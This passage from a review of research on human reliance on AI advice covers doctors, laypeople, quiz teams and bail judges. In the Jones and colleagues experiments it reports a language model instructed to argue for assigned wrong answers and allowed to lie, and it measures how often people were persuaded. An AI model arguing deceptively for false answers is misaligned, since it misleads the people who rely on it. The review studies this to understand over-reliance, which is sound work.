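| Huang and colleagues | 35% on average | 48% to 56% | 57% |

The rows use different scales, so they can't be compared with each other. In every row, the doctors improved with the AI but scored no higher than the AI alone. *Better Together* (Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier trial of treatment decisions, in which doctors using a chatbot scored about the same as the AI alone. Answers that could cause mild to moderate harm were less common with the chatbot (3.7%) than without it (5.3%), while the rate of answers that could cause severe harm was nearly identical.

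*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines the harm that a treatment plan could do. The researchers built a test from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. A plan lost marks for including harmful actions and for leaving out important ones, with much heavier penalties for the more dangerous errors.

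A later version of the paper adds a randomised trial from April 2026 with 101 general doctors and GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the other studies. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Plans were modestly better when AI was available, but the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that many doctors hardly used the AI. Doctors messaged the supplied GPT-5.4 in only 222 of the 404 cases where AI was allowed, and sent an average of 1.8 messages when they did. Those who used AI scored considerably higher than those who didn't, but doctors chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

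Doctors who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if these doctors had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers. The combined plans would have outscored the model's answers because the doctors had thought of appropriate actions that the model missed.

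Doctors who left out a recommendation may have rejected correct advice, which would be under-reliance, but they may also have overlooked it or thought it too obvious to write down. Wu and colleagues say that their automatic grader often treated implied actions as missing, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The scoring also ignored cost, so a long plan with several extra tests would lose little unless the tests could hurt the patient. The comparison of what each side left out covers only appropriate actions, so it doesn't measure how often doctors copied harmful advice from GPT-5.4 into their plans, which would be the equivalent of the 17 lost answers in the CORA study.

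## Laypeople and quiz experts advised by language models

The dermatologists who used CORA never found out during the session whether its advice was right, so they had little chance to learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test the effect of such feedback. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and allowed it to lie.

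The 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and each had two possible answers. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The researchers wanted questions that people find hard, and the students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

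Participants first answered every question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct.

### An advisor with a record

The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. The always-right advisor argued for the correct answer in all four, the half-right advisor in two and the always-wrong advisor in none. Each advisor agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice.

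In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the advisor argued against the participant's answer regardless of the advisor's earlier record. Even an "always-right" advisor could therefore be wrong in that conversation.

Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about, and the advisor was right about half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and some received one-line hints instead of conversations. The fifth question in that experiment was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the advisor was always wrong. The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer after the fifth conversation.

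| Advisor's first four answers | Unsure, feedback (Exp. 1) | Unsure, no feedback (Exp. 2) | Sure and right, feedback (Exp. 3) | Sure and right, no feedback (Exp. 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The four percentages from Experiment 3 are all over-reliance rates, because every student in those groups started with the right answer. Jones and colleagues describe the contrast between 67% and 21% as people learning to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones. That is fair, but in this case two thirds of the students with the helpful model gave up a correct answer because they trusted it.

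The students acted reasonably. The always-right advisor had just disagreed with two of their confident answers, feedback had shown it was right both times, and nothing warned them that it was about to change. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that people without feedback prefer an always-wrong advisor.

The experimenters also set how often the AI was right in disagreements (q). In the fifth conversation, q was about 50% in Experiments 1, 2 and 4 and zero in Experiment 3. The results therefore measure how people switch, not whether a person or a language model is more likely to be right. A model that answered these questions freely would have a much higher q. Since people scored about 50%, q would roughly equal the model's accuracy if people's errors were independent of the model's.

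### What feedback changed

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, people became warier of the always-wrong advisor, but 61% of those who were unsure still took its answer. The participants in that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They thought it was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

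Berger, Burton and colleagues had earlier re-examined human–AI studies and found that none had varied feedback experimentally. Experiment 3 did, and the effect on switching was large. This result doesn't show that feedback improves final accuracy, because the fifth question was designed so that people who had learned to trust a good advisor would do worse on it.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than building it up from a low start. The unsure participants fit this description, accepting about 90% of the advice in Experiment 2 without any evidence that the advisor was reliable. The confident students fit it less well. Feedback on an always-right advisor raised switching from 38% to 67%, which is unlikely to be due to chance with about 50 students in each group. A good record apparently gave the advisor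 extra influence over people who were sure of their answers.

The experiments may also exaggerate how badly people judge an advisor without feedback. Someone who is usually right can infer that an advisor who often agrees with them is probably accurate too. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Participants had answered exactly half of the first four questions correctly, and every advisor agreed with them exactly half the time. Earlier studies in which advisors gave numerical estimates found that people could adjust to an advisor's quality without feedback. People can recognize a bad advisor from an estimate that is centuries off, but they may not from a wrong choice between two plausible answers.

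Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, they estimated that the always-right advisor had said fewer incorrect things than the always-wrong one. They also resisted false claims more than true ones in the first four conversations, when they felt sure about the questions. But they seem to have treated each false claim as a separate problem, and by the fifth conversation they were as willing to follow the always-wrong advisor as the always-right one.

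### When being right helped the advisor

If a question has only two possible answers, an advisor who disagrees with someone is right exactly when that person's first answer was wrong. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of advice. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from those rates in the same way as for the pooled experiments. A negative c means people lean towards accepting advice.

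| Source of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-line hint, no feedback (Exp. 3) | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| Conversation, no feedback (Exp. 3) | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Language model, fifth conversation (Exp. 4) | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human advisor, fifth conversation (Exp. 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The top two rows come from disagreements over the first four questions in Experiment 3. A hint was only a statement that a given answer was correct. People were about as reluctant to follow these hints as they were to take advice in the pooled experiments, where c was 0.63. Conversation made people inclined to accept advice instead. It also helped them distinguish right advice from wrong, perhaps because a false position is harder to defend under questioning.

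People accepted right advice from language models more often than wrong advice only when they were already confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements with language models from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the advisor's record could have influenced the result. According to their statistical model, people who were 50% confident would accept right advice 83% of the time and wrong advice 82% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. The gap widened mostly because people with correct answers became much harder to mislead as their confidence rose.

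Confidence alone was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A confident person with the right answer may have had a sound reason for it, which they could use to test the model's argument.

Some of the advantage of being right came from the language model's concessions. It conceded in 8.0% of conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Almost half of these concessions came from one question, in which the model had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size on day 5 instead of day 9. Without the conversations in which the model conceded, the overall advantage of being right was no longer quite statistically significant, but the link with confidence became stronger.

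### Compared with human advisors

The adults recruited online for Experiment 4 all received feedback. Some discussed the questions with GPT-5, and others with another participant who was told to argue for a set answer. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisor in 65%.

Those figures include conversations in which the advisor and the participant agreed from the start, so they are not switching rates. In the fifth conversation, where the two always disagreed, about 71% of people advised by the language model switched to its answer, compared with 48% of those advised by a human. The language model's rate was 90% if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

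The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions. In 48% of conversations, they had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A human advisor with a perfect record may have gained little influence because the arguments were so poor.

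Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those talking to the language model recognised it as an AI. Of those talking to a person, 53% wrongly guessed that it was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly. The language model's lead therefore probably came from what it wrote rather than from a general preference for machine advice. That lead is weak evidence of how the model would compare with a physics teacher. Participants seemed better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when it came from a person (d′ of 0.83 against 0.44), but the difference in how much being right helped human and AI advisors persuade them was not statistically significant.

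### Quiz teams and their AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who knew a lot about the subject. In June 2025 they ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before play, each team picked two AI teammates by nickname, with no information about how good they were.

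A team that won a buzzer question earned a bonus question in three parts. For each part, the players discussed it and gave a first answer. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation from each AI teammate, and settled on a final answer, which counted for points. The study covers 1,440 of these decisions.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by choosing a correct AI answer whenever either AI had one.

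Teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither their first answer nor either AI's answer was correct. They may have found it through discussion or in an AI's explanation. Differences in grading could also explain some of these cases. Human judges checked the teams' answers, while software scored the AIs' answers, so if the software rejected a correct AI answer and a team adopted it, the team would appear to have found the answer itself.

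### What 3.9% and 1.7% are shares of

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%, far below the rates in the other studies. The 3.9% is a share of 998 cases in which the team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI gave the right one. The 1.7% is a share of 666 cases in which the first answer was right, but in 604 of those an AI had given the same answer, which makes a team much less likely to abandon its own.

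The following table separates the cases by whether an AI supported the team's first answer. The error counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Team's first answer | AI support for it | Cases | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Neither AI | 967 | 19 kept it (2.0%) |
| Wrong | One AI | 31 | 20 kept it (64.5%) |
| Right | Neither AI | 62 | 8 gave it up (12.9%) |
| Right | At least one AI | 604 | 3 gave it up (0.5%) |

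When neither AI supported the team, it was about six times as likely to give up a right answer (over-reliance, 12.9%) as to keep a wrong one (under-reliance, 2.0%). Gor and colleagues say that teams erred mainly through under-reliance, which is true of the number of errors (39 against 11) but not of these rates. The 12.9% is based on only 62 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 23%.

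The 2.0% is low partly because in 810 of the 967 cases the team was unsure or had no answer, and so had little to defend. When teams were confident and neither AI agreed with them, they kept a wrong answer in 13 of 157 cases (8.3%) and gave up a right one in 5 of 56 (8.9%). These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7, compared with 0.74 for the dermatologists advised by CORA. The comparison somewhat favors the quiz teams, because the study counts any change from a wrong answer as avoiding under-reliance, even a change to another wrong answer.

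The published counts of 998 and 666 cases add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. Gor and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The rates are probably still useful as a guide, but they aren't reliable to the decimal place.

Unlike the experiments with set answers, the tournaments allow an estimate of q. The team or at least one of the two AIs was right in 81.2% of cases. By subtraction, only the team was right in 3.6% of cases and only an AI in 38.4%, so when only one side was right, it was the AIs about 91% of the time. This counts the AIs as right if either was, although the team still had to work out which one. For a single AI picked at random, the counts suggest a q of about 73%.

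The question writers deliberately looked for weaknesses in people and in AI systems, which affected both figures. An ordinary quiz or newer models would give a different q.

The recorded first answer can also hide over-reliance within a team. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* page describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams discussed Luxembourg but moved towards the AIs' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels. If a player thinks of the right answer but the team doesn't submit it as its first answer, the study records the team as wrong from the start.

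### Why stated confidence was little help

One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI also answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, while the other made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The team kept its answer, but would have lost the points if it had followed the more confident AI.

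Gor and colleagues found that when people and AIs disagreed, choosing by the models' confidence scores was right only about half the time. One reason is that the AIs' builders produced the scores in different ways. An AI with a score of 93% is not necessarily more likely to be right than another with a score of 87%, even if each AI is usually more accurate when its own score is higher.

Even comparable confidence scores would be a weaker guide to who is right when the AI and the team disagree. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the questions where it states 90% confidence. If the team is also right on 90% of those questions, and the two make errors independently, q for those questions is only 50%.

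The evidence that the AIs' confidence scores were useless is thin. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they changed an answer. Teams chose by confidence score in only about 11 cases and were right in six. In most of the cases that agreement between the AIs had not settled, players relied on their own knowledge and were right 91% of the time. They may have used the confidence scores only when they had nothing better to go on, so those questions were probably harder than average. Nobody tested how teams would have done if they had always followed the higher score.

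### A second AI that takes the team's side

When one AI supported a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). When neither AI supported the wrong answer, teams kept it in only 2.0% of cases. Teams that were initially confident kept a wrong answer in 81% of cases when one AI supported it.

Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but an AI's agreement is also evidence that the answer is right. The human team answered before seeing either AI's output, and a quiz question has many possible wrong answers, so two independent sources rarely give the same wrong one.

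The published counts show at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other did not. In the 31 cases above, the team and one AI were wrong and the other AI was right. The team was therefore right in at least 86% of these splits, so sticking with its first answer was usually correct.

Teams did slightly better than if they had always kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. They gave up a right answer in at most three of 183 cases and dropped a wrong one in 11 of 31. They kept the wrong answer in the other 20, or 64.5%. That rate is high because it covers only the minority of cases where keeping their own answer, a sensible rule overall, failed. Bias may also have contributed, but the rate alone doesn't show that. Always switching to the AI's answer would have fixed those 20 answers and spoiled about 180 correct ones.

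Agreement between the two AIs was also a strong signal. When both gave the same answer and the team had a different one, the team kept a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but in their detailed counts, teams gave up correct answers only when the two AIs differed.

### Why quiz teams resisted wrong advice better

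Feedback can't explain much of the difference between the two studies. Quiz teams could learn from their scores, but participants in Experiments 1 and 4 also received feedback and still accepted most wrong advice. Feedback does seem to have helped quiz teams learn which AI to trust. They tended to pick the more accurate AIs for later games, and when the AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one more often as the tournaments went on. But each round had a different theme, so some of that improvement could come from easier questions.

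The quiz players had a stronger incentive to be right because they were competing in front of opponents, with $150 for the winning team. The students in Experiments 1 to 3 received course credit and the online participants a fixed payment, whether or not their answers were correct. In Experiment 1, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes out of a possible five. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, which suggests that low effort contributed to the high switching rates. Neither study varied the rewards, so it is unknown how much low effort contributed.

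Expertise may explain why the quiz teams were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. An experienced player may recognise a correct answer they couldn't recall, or know a fact that rules out a wrong one. But the evidence for this within each study is weaker than the contrast between the studies. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly were slightly more accurate but no harder to persuade. The quiz teams that were better at answering questions weren't better at using AI. Both groups may have varied too little in expertise to show an effect, since nearly all the quiz players were experienced and few of the other participants claimed advanced knowledge.

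The best-supported explanation for the laypeople's high over-reliance is that their advisor could argue. Experiment 3 randomly assigned students to a conversation or a one-line hint, and always gave wrong advice on the fifth question. Of the students who had a conversation, 42% were persuaded to give up a correct answer, compared with 17% of those who got a hint. The quiz AIs showed a short explanation but couldn't respond to objections, and they weren't instructed to defend an answer they would not have chosen.

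## Whether explanations help people choose the right side

An explanation that helps people judge advice should lead them to accept more of the correct advice but no more of the wrong advice, and ideally less. An explanation that only makes the AI sound more convincing will make people accept more of both. Accuracy can rise in either case if the AI is usually right.

### Why early studies couldn't tell

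Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier research had missed the difference between explanations that help people choose the right side and explanations that simply persuade them to agree with the AI. They listed eight studies of AI systems that explained their advice. In all eight, the AI would have done better alone than with a person, so explanations that simply persuaded people to agree would also have helped.

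Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone with AI support saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. Each version had about 100 participants, who earned money for correct answers and found out after each review whether they were right.

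Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's chosen answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

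The same study also tested showing people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve.

### Judging the price of a used car

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Nidhi Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 12 of the 16. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

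One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. The other two groups saw the same displays with a short explanation of each verdict. Some of the rates below are calculated from the published shares of trials.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
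| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Across all groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. The AI was correct in most of these (20.8% of all trials), so only about a third of the overrides were right. People would have scored 75% by always following the AI, and overriding it at random would have been right a quarter of the time. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at recognizing when it was wrong.

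With the richest display, people followed correct advice more often than with the plainest, but they also overrode wrong advice less often. Accuracy rose by 5 points because the AI was right three times out of four. If it had been right half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have added only about half a point. In the signal detection model, people became more willing to accept advice (c moved from −0.31 to −0.56) but hardly better at telling correct advice from wrong (d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38).

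Mishra and colleagues did not record people's answers before showing them the advice and had no group that worked without AI, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from these data. Someone who ignored the advice and judged 60% of cars correctly would appear to follow 60% of the correct advice and override 60% of the wrong advice. The comparison between displays is still sound, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

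Explanations alone had a milder effect than the richest display. With them, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a drop that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ reliably between correct and wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as better judgment. They note that Schemmer and colleagues, who did record first answers, had seen a similar pattern with hotel reviews, where explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but no less likely to resist wrong advice.

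Showing the separate verdicts did more harm. When the photographs and the specifications led the model to the same conclusion, participants who saw this followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants couldn't have known this, because they weren't told which answers were correct. In many real systems, agreement probably is evidence that the AI is right, and trusting it would be less of a mistake.

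Feedback alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Those who saw a neutrally worded explanation from GPT-4o followed its predictions more often than those who saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive raised reliance less than neutral ones did, possibly because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

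### A result in the other direction

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found an improvement both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten four-option LSAT questions, of which ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Twenty students received each kind of support. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who based them on a test-preparation book.

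| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answer | Recovered from wrong answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A student "recovered" by rejecting the AI's wrong answer and picking the right one. Students given the language model's explanations recovered most often, agreed most often with the AI's correct answers, and were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they still missed the right answer more than half the time.

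The advantage in accuracy is large and unlikely to be chance. The improvement in recovery is less certain, because it is 38 recoveries out of 80 compared with 22 out of 80, all on the same four questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, so one may be a copying error.

The study did not record students' answers before they saw the advice and had no unaided group, so the explanations may have helped students solve the questions rather than judge the advice. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a note of one or two sentences on every option, covering what it meant and how it related to the argument. If students saw all four notes, they could read a description of the right answer even when the AI recommended another. The notes may also have made the questions easier to read, because the test was in English, which was probably a second language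 for most of the students. The researchers did not test how well the students knew English.

This also makes the comparison with the experts less fair than it looks. Bansal and colleagues had written an argument for each wrong option, so a student who got wrong advice with an expert explanation probably read a case for the wrong answer. The language model had instructions to describe the options instead. Its explanations may have done better because of their content, even if the experts wrote just as well.

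### What a reader can check

The clearest difference between the used cars and the LSAT is whether people can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. If the explanation is that option B only repeats something the argument already assumes, a student can check this by rereading the argument. The fair price of a car depends on what similar cars sell for, which the listing doesn't show. If the explanation is that the mileage is low, a buyer can confirm this and still not know whether the price is too high.

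Mishra and colleagues make the same point about their own result. They draw on work by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations are most useful when people can use them to check whether an answer is right. The income and exam predictions in the study by Marusich and colleagues are even harder to check. Even if someone has a degree and graduates tend to earn more, that person may still earn little.

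Yet explanations don't always help, even when the question contains everything needed to answer it. They brought no overall gain for readers of the beer reviews, who had the whole text in front of them, or on the LSAT questions that Bansal and colleagues also used. Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Everything needed was on the screen, but students who saw language-model explanations recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. With 20 students per group, that difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanations helped students catch mistakes.

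A smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle did record first answers. Twenty-seven students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Among 206 cases where the student and the AI had initially disagreed, the explanation made almost no difference:

- When the AI was right, students had the right answer 65% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 62% after the explanation.
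- When the AI was wrong, they had the right answer 34% of the time at both points.

Overall, students became more confident after the explanation but not more accurate. They had already decided twice by then, which may have made them less open to changing their decision again.

The form of an explanation probably matters here. To check a written description of a visual pattern, a reader has to turn the words back into shapes and positions. An LSAT explanation is in words, like the question, so the two are easy to compare. This difference fits the results, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations. Their studies therefore can't show which difference mattered.

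Some evidence suggests that people do use explanations to catch visible errors. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers specifically. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants described comparing the explanation with the evidence and finding mistakes in the AI's reasoning. These self-reports are evidence that such checking happens, but they don't measure how often it works. Checking can also go wrong, as when the dermatologists using CORA saw support for a wrong answer in the passages it cited.

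Reading an explanation also takes attention away from the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which people spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They liked having explanations but accepted about as much advice without them.

### Making people think first

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't examine it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general opinion of an AI and then stop looking closely at its individual answers. They tested "cognitive forcing", designing the software so that people have to think before they accept its advice.

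The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, wrong on a quarter of the meals, gave a suggestion with an explanation. Some participants saw both immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if its advice appeared immediately and 27% of the time with forcing. People without AI picked the right one 49% of the time. No group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the gap between 8% and 49% doesn't measure the harm done by explanations.

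Over all the meals, however, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Judging by these averages, they must have done about 5 points worse with forcing when the AI was right. This loss was much smaller than the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong, so forcing did seem to make people more selective. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain.

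Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, when the task was to choose both the ingredient and the best replacement. For choosing the ingredient alone, the two groups gained about equally when the AI was wrong, so the difference may be less general than it sounds.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex. The more they trusted and liked the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Marusich and colleagues describe a similar drawback in a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which compared ways to help people rely appropriately on language models. Constant disclaimers tended to help, while other methods could reduce over-reliance but made people slower to decide.

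## Judges and prescribers who override a computer's advice at work

In most of the experiments, the researchers knew the right answer to every case, and participants who made a mistake lost little. Judges and doctors also override automated advice in their daily work, where mistakes have real consequences and no experimenter has set the system's error rate. But workplaces seldom record what people would have decided before they saw the advice, and in court, researchers often cannot observe who was right.

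### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, these judges decided in 37,855 cases whether to release the defendant before trial. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

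Judges received a report on each defendant that gave an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

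A judge may agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier but override it because she is willing to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. She predicts better than the algorithm if fewer of the people she released committed misconduct than would have under the rule.

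### What detained defendants would have done

This comparison has a selective labels problem, because researchers can observe misconduct only among people a judge released. Some of the 80% with the lowest scores were detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that their scores don't reflect.

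The court's rota offered a way around the problem. Judges took turns on shifts, so judges who worked at similar times saw a similar mix of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this in four steps:

1. They took all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group she released and the misconduct rate among those she released.
2. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so almost no outcomes were missing. Since all judges saw a similar mix, these judges' figures were a good guide to the whole group.
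3. They drew a line through the figures for all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave the misconduct rate they would expect if everyone in the group had gone free.
4. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate, and compared every judge with it.

At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

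These results depend heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. Without the rota, researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the best and worst cases beyond that. By this method, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

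The published averages are enough to estimate how often each side was right. The two rates for detained defendants rely on the extended lines.

| Algorithm recommended | Judge decided | Defendants per 100 | Misconduct if free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Release | 74 | 14% |
| Release | Detain | 10 | about 10% (estimated) |
| Detain | Release | 9 | 29% |
| Detain | Detain | 7 | about 8% (estimated) |

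The two middle rows show the disagreements. The algorithm counts as right if a person it recommended detaining committed misconduct, or if a person it recommended releasing would not have. By this definition, it was right in about 62% of disagreements (q), or between 55% and 67% allowing for sampling error in the estimate for people it recommended releasing.

Judges released some people against the algorithm's advice, and 71% of them committed no misconduct. A judge reviewing those cases would see mostly good results and might conclude that her overrides were sound. She could not see that many of the people she detained would have been safer to release.

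The table also implies that about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 16% of the defendants judges did release. This is surprising, and sampling error alone could put the rate for detained defendants anywhere from zero to about 20%. The claim that most judges do worse than chance is therefore much less certain than the claim that most do worse than the algorithm.

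### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups by how likely each was to do worse than the algorithm. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. The better group is loosely defined, since it includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm.

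Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance, because it was the only clear link among the many background characteristics tested.

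Weaker and better judges differed most in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged, for example as a threat to the community, although these warnings did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often than better judges did and required drug treatment or supervision less often.

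Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they saw a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while free before trial, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

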